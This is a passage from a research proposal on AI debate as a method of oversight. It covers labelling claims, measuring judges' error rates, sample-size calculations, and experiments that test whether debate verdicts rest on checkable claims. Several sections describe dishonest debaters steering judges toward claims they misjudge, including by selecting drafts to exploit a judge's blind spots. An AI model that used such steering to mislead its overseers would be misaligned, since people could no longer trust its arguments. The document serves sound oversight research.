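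Sometimes a claim builds on an earlier false one. Suppose Alice wrongly says that "his" refers to the brother, then concludes that Ines was protecting the brother. Mathematics datasets differ in how they treat the later claim. Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error, because they consider the correctness of later steps debatable. Pandit and colleagues count every step derived from a mistake as wrong. *StepMathAgent* (2025) gives a separate label to steps that are correct in isolation but follow from earlier errors. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong only if it relies on the earlier error.

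A separate label works best for debates, because a judge who accepts Alice's inference may have reasoned well from a premise they should have rejected. Counting both the premise and the inference as false acceptances would make the judge look more gullible than they are. For the same reason, readers should label a sufficiency claim only if they think the points it rests on are true.

AI models could reduce the cost, but they shouldn't make the final decision. Ding and colleagues ran five models over most of their labels, and people reviewed every label that any model disagreed with. Letting models certify labels without review is riskier. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that mathematicians reviewed 44 proofs that an AI judge had accepted and confirmed only 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proof. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026)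 measures whether a model can find the pairs whose labels people reject in tests made of near-identical sentence pairs. This measure is more informative than overall agreement, which can be high simply because most labels are right.

Another shortcut in mathematics is to label a step by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) notes that these labels are often very noisy and depend on the model that does the continuing. The equivalent in a debate would be to label a claim true if the side that made it was defending the right answer. This would be a serious mistake, because honest debaters misread stories and dishonest ones say many true things.

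### Asking new judges

The new judges must be people who haven't read the story. One group sees each claim on its own and estimates the probability that it is true. Another group does the same after reading the whole debate. The first group's answers show how plausible the claims sound, and the difference between the groups shows how much the debate helps people tell true claims from false ones.

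The claims-alone condition also tests whether an AI judge remembers the story. Michael and colleagues used public-domain stories that they thought GPT-4 had probably seen in training. If a model can tell true claims from false ones without any evidence, its results don't show how well it follows a debate.

Each judge should rate at most one claim per story, because one claim can reveal the answer to another. With 250 claims, five from each of 50 debates about different stories, a judge could rate one claim from each debate. Five judges would then cover every claim once, and 25 judges in each group would provide five ratings per claim.

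Asking judges about single claims may change how they decide the whole debate. A judge who has just been asked whether "his" refers to the brother will probably look harder at that line than someone who only has to pick a winner. Pandit and colleagues found a related effect when they asked AI models to find the first mistake in a solution, either directly or by labelling every step. Labelling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52 to 63 out of 100 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45 to 34, on a measure that requires a model to do well on both correct and faulty solutions. People may not react the same way, but the risk is large enough to justify a separate group of judges who read the debates and give only verdicts.

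With separate groups, nobody gives both a verdict and claim ratings, so researchers can compare the two only debate by debate. Another group could rate claims and then give a verdict. If its verdicts are about as accurate as the verdict-only group's, researchers can also use its answers to see how individual people get from claims to verdicts.

### What to report

The main results are the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates, reported separately for reading claims, claims that nothing cancels a reading, and sufficiency claims. Quotation claims can be used to check whether judges are paying attention, since software has already verified them. A judge accepts a claim by giving it a probability above 50%. The researchers should also report results at stricter thresholds, because a long argument may need judges to be much surer of each claim.

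Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models Pandit and colleagues tested, accepted about 98% of the correct steps and about 90% of the wrong ones (calculated from the two averages they report). It was still right about 61% of the time because 58% of the steps were correct.

The researchers should also report calibration, which means checking, for example, whether about 80% of the claims that judges rate 80% likely to be true are true. Michael and colleagues grouped their judges' probabilities into ten-point ranges and averaged the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. For final verdicts in human debates, the average gap was 11 points. With only 250 claims, five wider ranges would give steadier figures. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a judge who knows that 70% of claims are true and answers 70% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

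The theory of debate depends most on the claims that debaters lead the judge to. For each debate, two researchers should identify the claim on which it ended before they see the new ratings. This would usually be the main point disputed in the last round, or the original judge's stated reason for the verdict. If judges misjudge 10% of typical claims but 25% of these final claims, debaters may be steering towards claims that judges are bad at assessing. Alternatively, final claims may just be harder, since the easy disputes get settled earlier. Comparing them with other claims of the same kind that the readers found equally hard to label would help to separate these explanations.

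The last result is how well the claim ratings predict the verdict. For each debate, the researchers would compare the average ratings of its claims with the share of the verdict-only group that chose the right answer. They should also check whether the ratings predict verdicts better than simple cues, such as which side quoted more. If they don't, the judges may be choosing winners without relying on the claims. Even a strong link wouldn't prove that judges rely on the claims, because a clearly written story could make both the claims and the verdict easier to judge. Randomised experiments are better suited to separating these two explanations.

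It would also help to count how often judges reach the right verdict while misjudging a claim it depends on. Zheng and colleagues' mathematics data suggest that this could be common on hard questions. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a mistake on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the Olympiad-level problems in the Omni-MATH set. If debates follow the same pattern, correct verdicts will be weaker evidence that judges assessed the claims accurately when the questions are hard, which is when people most need help.

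### How many claims are enough

Suppose judges are right about 90% of claims and the researchers want to estimate this to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the claims were independent, the number needed would be

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

But claims from one debate are not independent. They share a story and a pair of debaters, so a judge who misunderstands the story may get several of them wrong. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results are for claims from the same debate. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different debates, and 1 if they are always identical. With m claims per debate, the required number of claims is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 5 and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the study needs about 250 claims from 50 debates.

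The value of 0.2 for ρ is a guess that a pilot study should replace. If ρ were 0.4, the study would need about 360 claims from 72 debates. Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that the choice of story determined whether verdicts were right, but claims from a single debate may be more alike than verdicts from different debates about one story. Their human debates cover about 54 stories, just enough for a study of 50 debates to use one debate per story. The results also depend on which judges take part. More ratings per claim help average out differences between judges, but they can't make up for having too few claims.

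Fifty debates would be enough to estimate overall accuracy but not the false-acceptance rate, which can be measured only on false claims. Just two of the five claims from each debate may be false. The table uses an assumed false-acceptance rate of about 10% and the same ρ of 0.2.

| Estimate | Margin | Claims needed | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims, five per debate | 5 points | about 250 | 50 |
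| False-acceptance rate, two false claims per debate | 5 points | about 166 false claims | 83 |
| False-acceptance rate for one kind of claim, one false claim per debate | 5 points | about 138 false claims | 138 |
| The same | 10 points | about 35 false claims | 35 |

If judges accept 30% of false claims instead of 10%, measuring that rate to within 5 points requires about 320 independent false claims instead of 138. Comparing final claims with the rest also requires many debates, since each debate has only one final claim. If judges were right about 80% of the final claims and 90% of the others, a study of 50 debates could measure the ten-point gap only to within about 12 points, and might miss it.

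A sensible first study would therefore use 50 debates to estimate ρ, count the false claims of each kind, and measure the error rates to within about 10 percentage points. A more precise study of each kind would need almost all of Michael and colleagues' 154 human debates, or many of Khan and colleagues' debates.

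## How to test whether checkable claims are what makes debate work

Even if judges assess most claims correctly, and reach the right verdict more often when they assess a debate's claims well, their verdicts might not depend on the claims. A clearly written story makes both the claims and the verdict easier to judge. To test whether verdicts depend on the claims, researchers have to change what judges know about the claims, keep the rest of the debate the same, and see whether the verdicts change.

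The experiments below test the leaf assumption, that debate helps because it narrows an argument to claims the judge can check. Each experiment randomly assigns judges to read either the original debates or an altered version. A further group should see only the answers, with no arguments, to show whether debate helps at all, since otherwise there is no benefit for the leaf assumption to explain. Elasky and Nakasako included such a group in an experiment they described on LessWrong in February 2026, in which weaker models judged stronger models' programs and puzzle solutions. In nearly every condition, judges who saw only the solutions were at least as accurate as judges who also read a debate.

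### Telling the judge which claims are true

The most direct treatment is to print a label beside each contested claim, marking it true or false. If judges reach wrong verdicts because they misjudge claims, the labels should make their verdicts more accurate.

No judge should get a label on the sufficiency claim, because that label would be the answer. A label on the claim that nothing cancels a reading would give the judge information about parts of the story that nobody quoted. So one group of judges should get labels only on reading claims, and a second group should also get labels on claims that nothing cancels a reading.

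Judges could also pick a side by counting labels, without reading the claims, because the honest debater will usually have more claims marked true. Researchers can prevent this by choosing debates in which both sides have the same number of true claims. In the ferry story, Alice and Bob might each make four true claims and one false one, with Bob's answer depending on his false one. Debates in which both answers are wrong would also help, because the judge can't succeed by picking the better-looking side. When both programs were wrong in one of Elasky and Nakasako's conditions, the judge gave the right verdict only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% when the two models argued for their programs without responding to each other.

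A second version of the treatment reverses a known share of the labels, say one in five. Khan and colleagues similarly marked genuine quotations as unverified, but these labels would concern what the quotations mean. Reversing the label on the claim where the debate ended should change more verdicts than reversing the label on a minor claim. If both changes have the same effect, judges are probably counting labels.

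The researchers should tell judges that one label in five is wrong. Otherwise they would be deceiving the judges, and a judge who discovers an error may stop trusting any of the labels. But once told, some judges will ignore the labels from the start, and their verdicts won't show what they would have done with reliable ones.

Other judges will trust labels too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them check the answers online. People became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. The label experiment should therefore include a few reversed labels that contradict a quotation the judge can see. A judge who accepts those labels is relying on them instead of assessing the claims.

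### Adding evidence and removing cues

Labels don't help a judge who never sees the relevant passage, so in this treatment someone who has read the whole story picks the passage that best settles the question, and the judge sees it separately from the debaters' speeches. A rise in accuracy shows how many verdicts were wrong because the debaters failed to present the evidence.

A reader who knows the answer can pick a passage that gives it away, so two comparison groups would help. One would read the debate with an equally long passage that is relevant but not decisive, to check that extra text isn't enough by itself. The other would read the decisive passage without the debate. If that group does as well as judges who read both, the arguments added nothing to the passage. The treatment also can't work for every question, because the evidence is sometimes too spread out for any short passage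 to convey, as Ought found with film reviews.

Researchers can test whether judges rely on cues such as speech length and number of quotations by making these equal for both debaters and seeing whether accuracy falls. Cutting the honest side's quotations would also remove evidence, so it is better to add material to the other side, such as genuine quotations that are irrelevant to the question. These make the debate duller to read, though, and attentive judges may penalise the debater who seems to have chosen them. If accuracy doesn't fall, judges may still be relying on another cue, such as a confident tone.

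The table shows what three imaginary judges, who all score 84%, would do. Judge A is right about every claim when the debate reveals decisive evidence and guesses otherwise. Judge B is right about 70% of claims and decides by the majority of five claims. Judge C relies on a cue such as the number of quotations.

| Treatment | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debates | 84% | 84% | 84% |
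| True labels on claims | 84% | 100% | 84% |
| Labels, one in five reversed | 84% | 94% | 84% |
| Decisive evidence added | 100% | 84% | 84% |
| Length and quotations equalised | 84% | 84% | 50% |

Each prediction depends on assumptions. Labels raise B's accuracy to 100% only if B believes them and the true claims all favour the right answer. With one label in five reversed, following the labels makes B right about 80% of claims instead of 70%, so the majority of five is right 94% of the time. A stays at 84% because labels on claims that don't settle the question can't help when the decisive evidence is missing. To stay there with reversed labels, A also has to trust the evidence over a label that contradicts it. C stays at 84% only if it ignores the labels. If C counts them, its accuracy will rise and its results will look like B's.

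The added passage raises A's score to 100% if every question has a decisive passage and the reader finds it. B's score stays the same if the passage doesn't make the five claims easier to judge, an assumption that is doubtful for real people. C's score stays the same because the passage belongs to neither side and so doesn't change which side has more quotations. C's score drops to 50% if the treatment completely removes the sign C relies on and C has no other basis for choosing a side.

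If true labels have no effect, the judge could resemble either A or C, so the label experiment shouldn't be run alone. Either equalising the cues or adding the evidence would distinguish A from C.

### Hidden and visible sources

Hidden-text debates may help judges mainly by giving them evidence from the source, as Elasky and colleagues suspect. An experiment with four groups could separate this effect from the benefit of checkable claims. Half the judges would be able to read the source. Within each half, some judges would read debates whose contested claims they can check, and the others would read debates whose contested claims they can't.

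Researchers could vary checkability without changing the subject by preparing two versions of each debate. In one, Alice says that Ines was protecting her brother when she spoke to the harbourmaster, and points to the lines that show it. In the other, Alice says that Ines's conduct throughout the story shows a protective nature. The debaters take the same sides in both versions, but in the second, a judge with ten minutes has no specific lines to check.

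Suppose that judges who can't see the source get 84% right with checkable claims and 74% with uncheckable ones. Both explanations predict this gap, because the lines Alice points to give judges evidence as well as something to check. The predictions differ for judges who can see the source. If debate helps only by giving judges evidence, these judges should do about equally well with both kinds of claims, perhaps 88%. If checkable claims help in their own right, these judges should also do worse with uncheckable ones, perhaps 78%.

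The visible half of the experiment is therefore more informative, but it is also where judges can most easily ignore the debate and work out the answer themselves. A tight time limit makes this harder, as does choosing questions that people can't answer from general knowledge. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people consulted a language model, they found signs that people may have answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy would beat both unaided people and the unaided model without anyone evaluating an argument.

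### Planting one flaw at a known step

If researchers plant a single flaw in an argument, they can check whether a judge who rejects the argument does so because of that flaw. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of oversight have mostly measured whether judges reach the right decision about a solution, and much less often whether they find its actual flaw.

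Models can be much better at judging whether an argument is sound than at finding its flaw. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked models either to call a mathematical proof correct or to name its first wrong step. On 350 olympiad-style proofs, GPT-5.4 told sound proofs from faulty ones 88.3% of the time, but gave the exact right answer only 72.3% of the time. In the 16% of proofs that make up the difference, it correctly called the proof faulty but named the wrong step. DeepSeek-v4-Pro did this in 23% of the proofs. The study did not involve debate, but a debate experiment could use the same two scores.

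The researchers would record whether the honest debater objects to the flawed step, whether the judge accepts the objection, and whether the verdict follows from it. They would also need a matching debate in which the step is sound and a dishonest debater objects to it, because otherwise a judge who accepts every objection would look perfect. Together, the two versions would give false-acceptance and false-rejection rates for a claim once the debate has reached it.

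Planted flaws may be easier or harder to notice than real ones, which is why Pandit and colleagues avoided them. A planted flaw can also leave traces, such as a change of style or a number that no longer matches a later line. Judges who know the experiment is about flaws will also look harder for them than people usually do.

### Letting the debaters practise

None of the treatments so far involves a debater who is trying to exploit the judge. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critics could agree with the proposer, so they had no need to mislead anyone. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong post about those experiments, a commenter objected that this sounded more like an elaborate grader than an adversarial debate. The respondent conceded that it wasn't adversarial. The commenter wondered about training debaters against themselves instead.

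An easier first step is to select speeches from many drafts. Researchers measure which claims a judge tends to get wrong. At each turn, the dishonest debater drafts many speeches, and a program keeps the one most likely to lead the argument to such a claim. If this lowers Judge B's accuracy on each claim from 70% to 60%, B's verdict accuracy falls from 84% to 68%. The honest debater's speeches should then be selected from many drafts too, because in theory an opponent can steer the argument toward claims the judge is more likely to get right. If accuracy recovers, the honest debater is countering the dishonest one's steering.

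Selecting the best drafts of speeches doesn't have to favour the dishonest side. Elasky and Nakasako used a reward score to pick the best of four drafts of each speech. On visual puzzles with one proposed solution, this improved debate by about 9 to 10 percentage points more than it improved consultancy. On the matching programming tasks, it favoured consultancy by about 2 points. But their debaters chose their own positions, so none was learning to defend an assigned answer.

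A debater's failure to exploit a judge is weak evidence of safety, since the debater might succeed with more practice. A debater that practices against a model judge may also find that model's blind spots but miss those that people have. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's verdicts but not those of most weaker models, so a result from model judges needs repeating with people before anyone relies on it.

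### Choosing the material

Researchers have to choose between material where they know whether each claim is true and material that resembles the work debate is meant for. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does one or two weeks' worth of research in twelve hours and returns something like a research paper. A debate about such a paper would involve claims about whether an experiment supports a conclusion, and no program can settle those.

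Mathematics is at the other extreme. Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, can confirm a step with near certainty. But Lean checks only the formal statement it receives, and someone has to translate the debater's sentence into that statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) attributes most defects in tests built on Lean to this translation. A translation can drop an assumption or reverse an implication and still be provable. Lean can also confirm a conclusion when the debater's proof of it contains an error. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a powerful prover may find another route from a to c, leaving an error in the step to b undetected.

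Wang and colleagues' system deals with this by breaking proofs into small steps and using Lean's result only when a model judges the translation faithful. With GPT-5.4, it found the exact first error, or correctly reported none, in 81.4% of the olympiad proofs. Relaxing the requirement for a faithful translation lowered this to 70.9%, slightly worse than GPT-5.4 without Lean. An experiment should therefore use Lean to label steps only after a person has compared the formal statement with the sentence the judge will read. A failed attempt at a formal proof does not show that the step is false, since it may be true but hard to prove.

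Errors planted in the formal proof itself can also be unsuitable, because a proof may be labelled wrong even though its mathematical argument is sound. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) contains Lean proofs with deliberate mistakes. In one example, two correct lines together imply the conclusion, but the labelled error is that the last command supposedly can't finish the proof. A person who judged that argument sound would be marked wrong.

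Programs are easier to test because anyone can run them, but the tests are sometimes wrong. When Elasky and Nakasako repaired one set of tasks, judges' measured accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points, more than most treatments could be expected to achieve. Tests also show only whether the whole program works. For *FindTheFlaws*, programmers reviewed 648 explanations that correctly said whether a program worked, and found problems in 323. Researchers would therefore have to label each claim separately, running the relevant line of code where possible.

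*FindTheFlaws* contains two other sets that suit these experiments. One has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution, a deliberately flawed one, and the number of the first wrong step. Experts revised most of the flawed solutions to convince non-experts, even those with time to search the internet. The other set has 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Two models each argued for both answers to 113 questions, and at least two experts reviewed every sentence. The arguments are close to one-round debates with most of the claims already labelled, so they are a good starting point for the label treatment.

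The same set shows that expert judgment is uncertain. Reviewers disagreed about 479 of 2,383 sentences on surgery, or one in five. On a separate set of medical questions that the researchers had chosen to be hard for GPT-4, neither of two clinicians picked the official answer for 97 of 319 questions, although they reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each.

*Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) presents a set of 414 short stories, half of which contain a planted contradiction. To create each contradiction, a model rewrote the rest of the story as if a fact from the opening were false, then put the original opening back. At least three people checked each contradiction. The data include both the passage that establishes the fact and the passage that conflicts with it, so they can be used to test claims that nothing in a story contradicts a particular reading. If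 Alice says that the story is consistent, Bob can refute her by quoting the two passages, and a judge can check the conflict without reading anything else. The stories average only 731 words, but another 200 average about 2,700.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the use that Buhl and colleagues have in mind. Its dataset contains 713 pairs of papers and errors. Models inserted the errors into machine-learning papers that a leading conference had accepted in 2025, and each error undermines one of the paper's main claims. GPT 5, the best of the five models tested, included the erroneous passage among the ten passages it ranked most likely to contain the error only 39.1% of the time. Newer models will probably do better, partly because they may have been trained on the original papers. Accepted papers also contain mistakes of their own, so a debater may object to a real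 error that the experimenters don't know about.

| Material | What the labels show | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs from Wang and colleagues | First wrong step, located by experts | Status of later steps; most people can't follow the proofs |
| Science solutions from *FindTheFlaws* | First wrong step, planted | Naturally occurring errors |
| Two-sided arguments from *FindTheFlaws* | Every sentence, reviewed by experts | Certainty, since experts often disagree; current debaters are far stronger than the models that wrote them |
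| Programs from *FindTheFlaws* | Whether the program works, confirmed by tests | Labels for every claim about the program |
| Stories from Ahuja and colleagues | Both halves of a contradiction | Questions about motive, where reading claims are hardest |
| Papers from Xi and colleagues | Passage with the planted error | Assurance that there are no other errors |

No set in the table is good enough alone. A sensible compromise is to develop each treatment on material with definite labels, then repeat it on material that resembles research, though the second result will be noisier.

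### How many judgments an experiment needs

Most of these experiments compare the accuracy of two groups. Suppose one group gets 84% of verdicts right and the other 74%, the difference Michael and colleagues found between debate and consultancy. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is then

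n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.10² ≈ 260

The large effects in the table of imaginary judges would take far fewer judgments to detect. About 50 per group would be enough to tell 84% from 100%. But a real group of judges is likely to be a mixture. If 50% resemble A, 30% B and 20% C, true labels raise the group's accuracy by only about 5 points, added evidence raises it by 8, and equalising the cues lowers it by about 7. Detecting the 5-point gain from labels takes about 730 judgments per group. A study with 100 per group would probably detect no effect, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that verdicts don't depend on claims.

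Testing several treatments also makes it more likely that one will appear to work by luck. A simple correction for comparing three treatments with one control group raises the required sample from 260 to about 345 per group, or 1,380 across all four groups.

The experiment with hidden and visible sources needs more judgments because its main result is a difference between two differences, so random error comes from four groups instead of two. Researchers need about 500 judgments per group, or 2,000 in total, to detect a 10-point gap between the effect of checkability with a hidden source and its effect with a visible one.

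These figures assume independent judgments. Michael and colleagues' collection has only 154 human debates, so several people would have to read each one, and a confusing debate may mislead all of them. If five people in a group read each debate and their verdicts have an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the number of judgments needed rises from 260 to about 470. Using the same debates in every group offsets some of this increase, because a confusing debate then lowers accuracy in all the groups.

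A study that compares people with a fixed benchmark can use fewer people than one that compares two groups. Recchia and colleagues planned *Confirmation bias* around 192 people, which gave them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation) when comparing people's accuracy with the known accuracy of the model they consulted. If they had instead compared two equal groups drawn from the same 192 people, the chance of detecting an effect that size would have been about 28%.

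### A sensible order

Researchers should first test judges on flaws planted in short proofs or science solutions, because the other experiments matter less if judges can't assess a claim once a debate has reached it. Guan and Hou likewise recommend checking leaf claims before training anything. The critics should be better than the unaided judge at spotting errors, as Elasky and colleagues' results suggest, so that the judge can benefit from them. The leaf assumption would lose support if judges accepted invented objections almost as often as real ones, or if debate raised the number of flawed arguments that judges reject but not the number they reject for the right reason.

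The next easiest experiment is to equalise length and quotations, which researchers can do with published story debates. A large fall in accuracy would mean that much of debate's success in those stories came from these cues. Researchers should repeat the experiment with different padding before drawing that conclusion, because the irrelevant quotations may have confused judges who had been reading carefully.

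The label and evidence treatments can then use the same debates and control group. By this stage the researchers should have measured how often judges misjudge the claims. If judges get 30% of claims wrong, yet correct labels barely change their verdicts in a study large enough to detect a 5-point gain, the verdicts evidently don't depend much on those claims. The same result would be only weak evidence of this if judges were already right about nearly all the claims, because the labels would add little information.

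The hidden-and-visible experiment, which takes 2,000 judgments, is worth running only if the earlier results don't refute the leaf assumption. It should check whether checkable claims help only when the source is hidden, which would suggest that the debates had helped by supplying text.

Tests with practised debaters come last because they are the most expensive and because researchers need the earlier measurements to know what the debaters should steer towards. Judges will probably lose some accuracy when only the dishonest side practises. If their accuracy stays low, or keeps falling, after the honest side has had the same practice, that would count against the leaf assumption. The final comparison should use research papers or expert arguments as well as stories, with people as judges.
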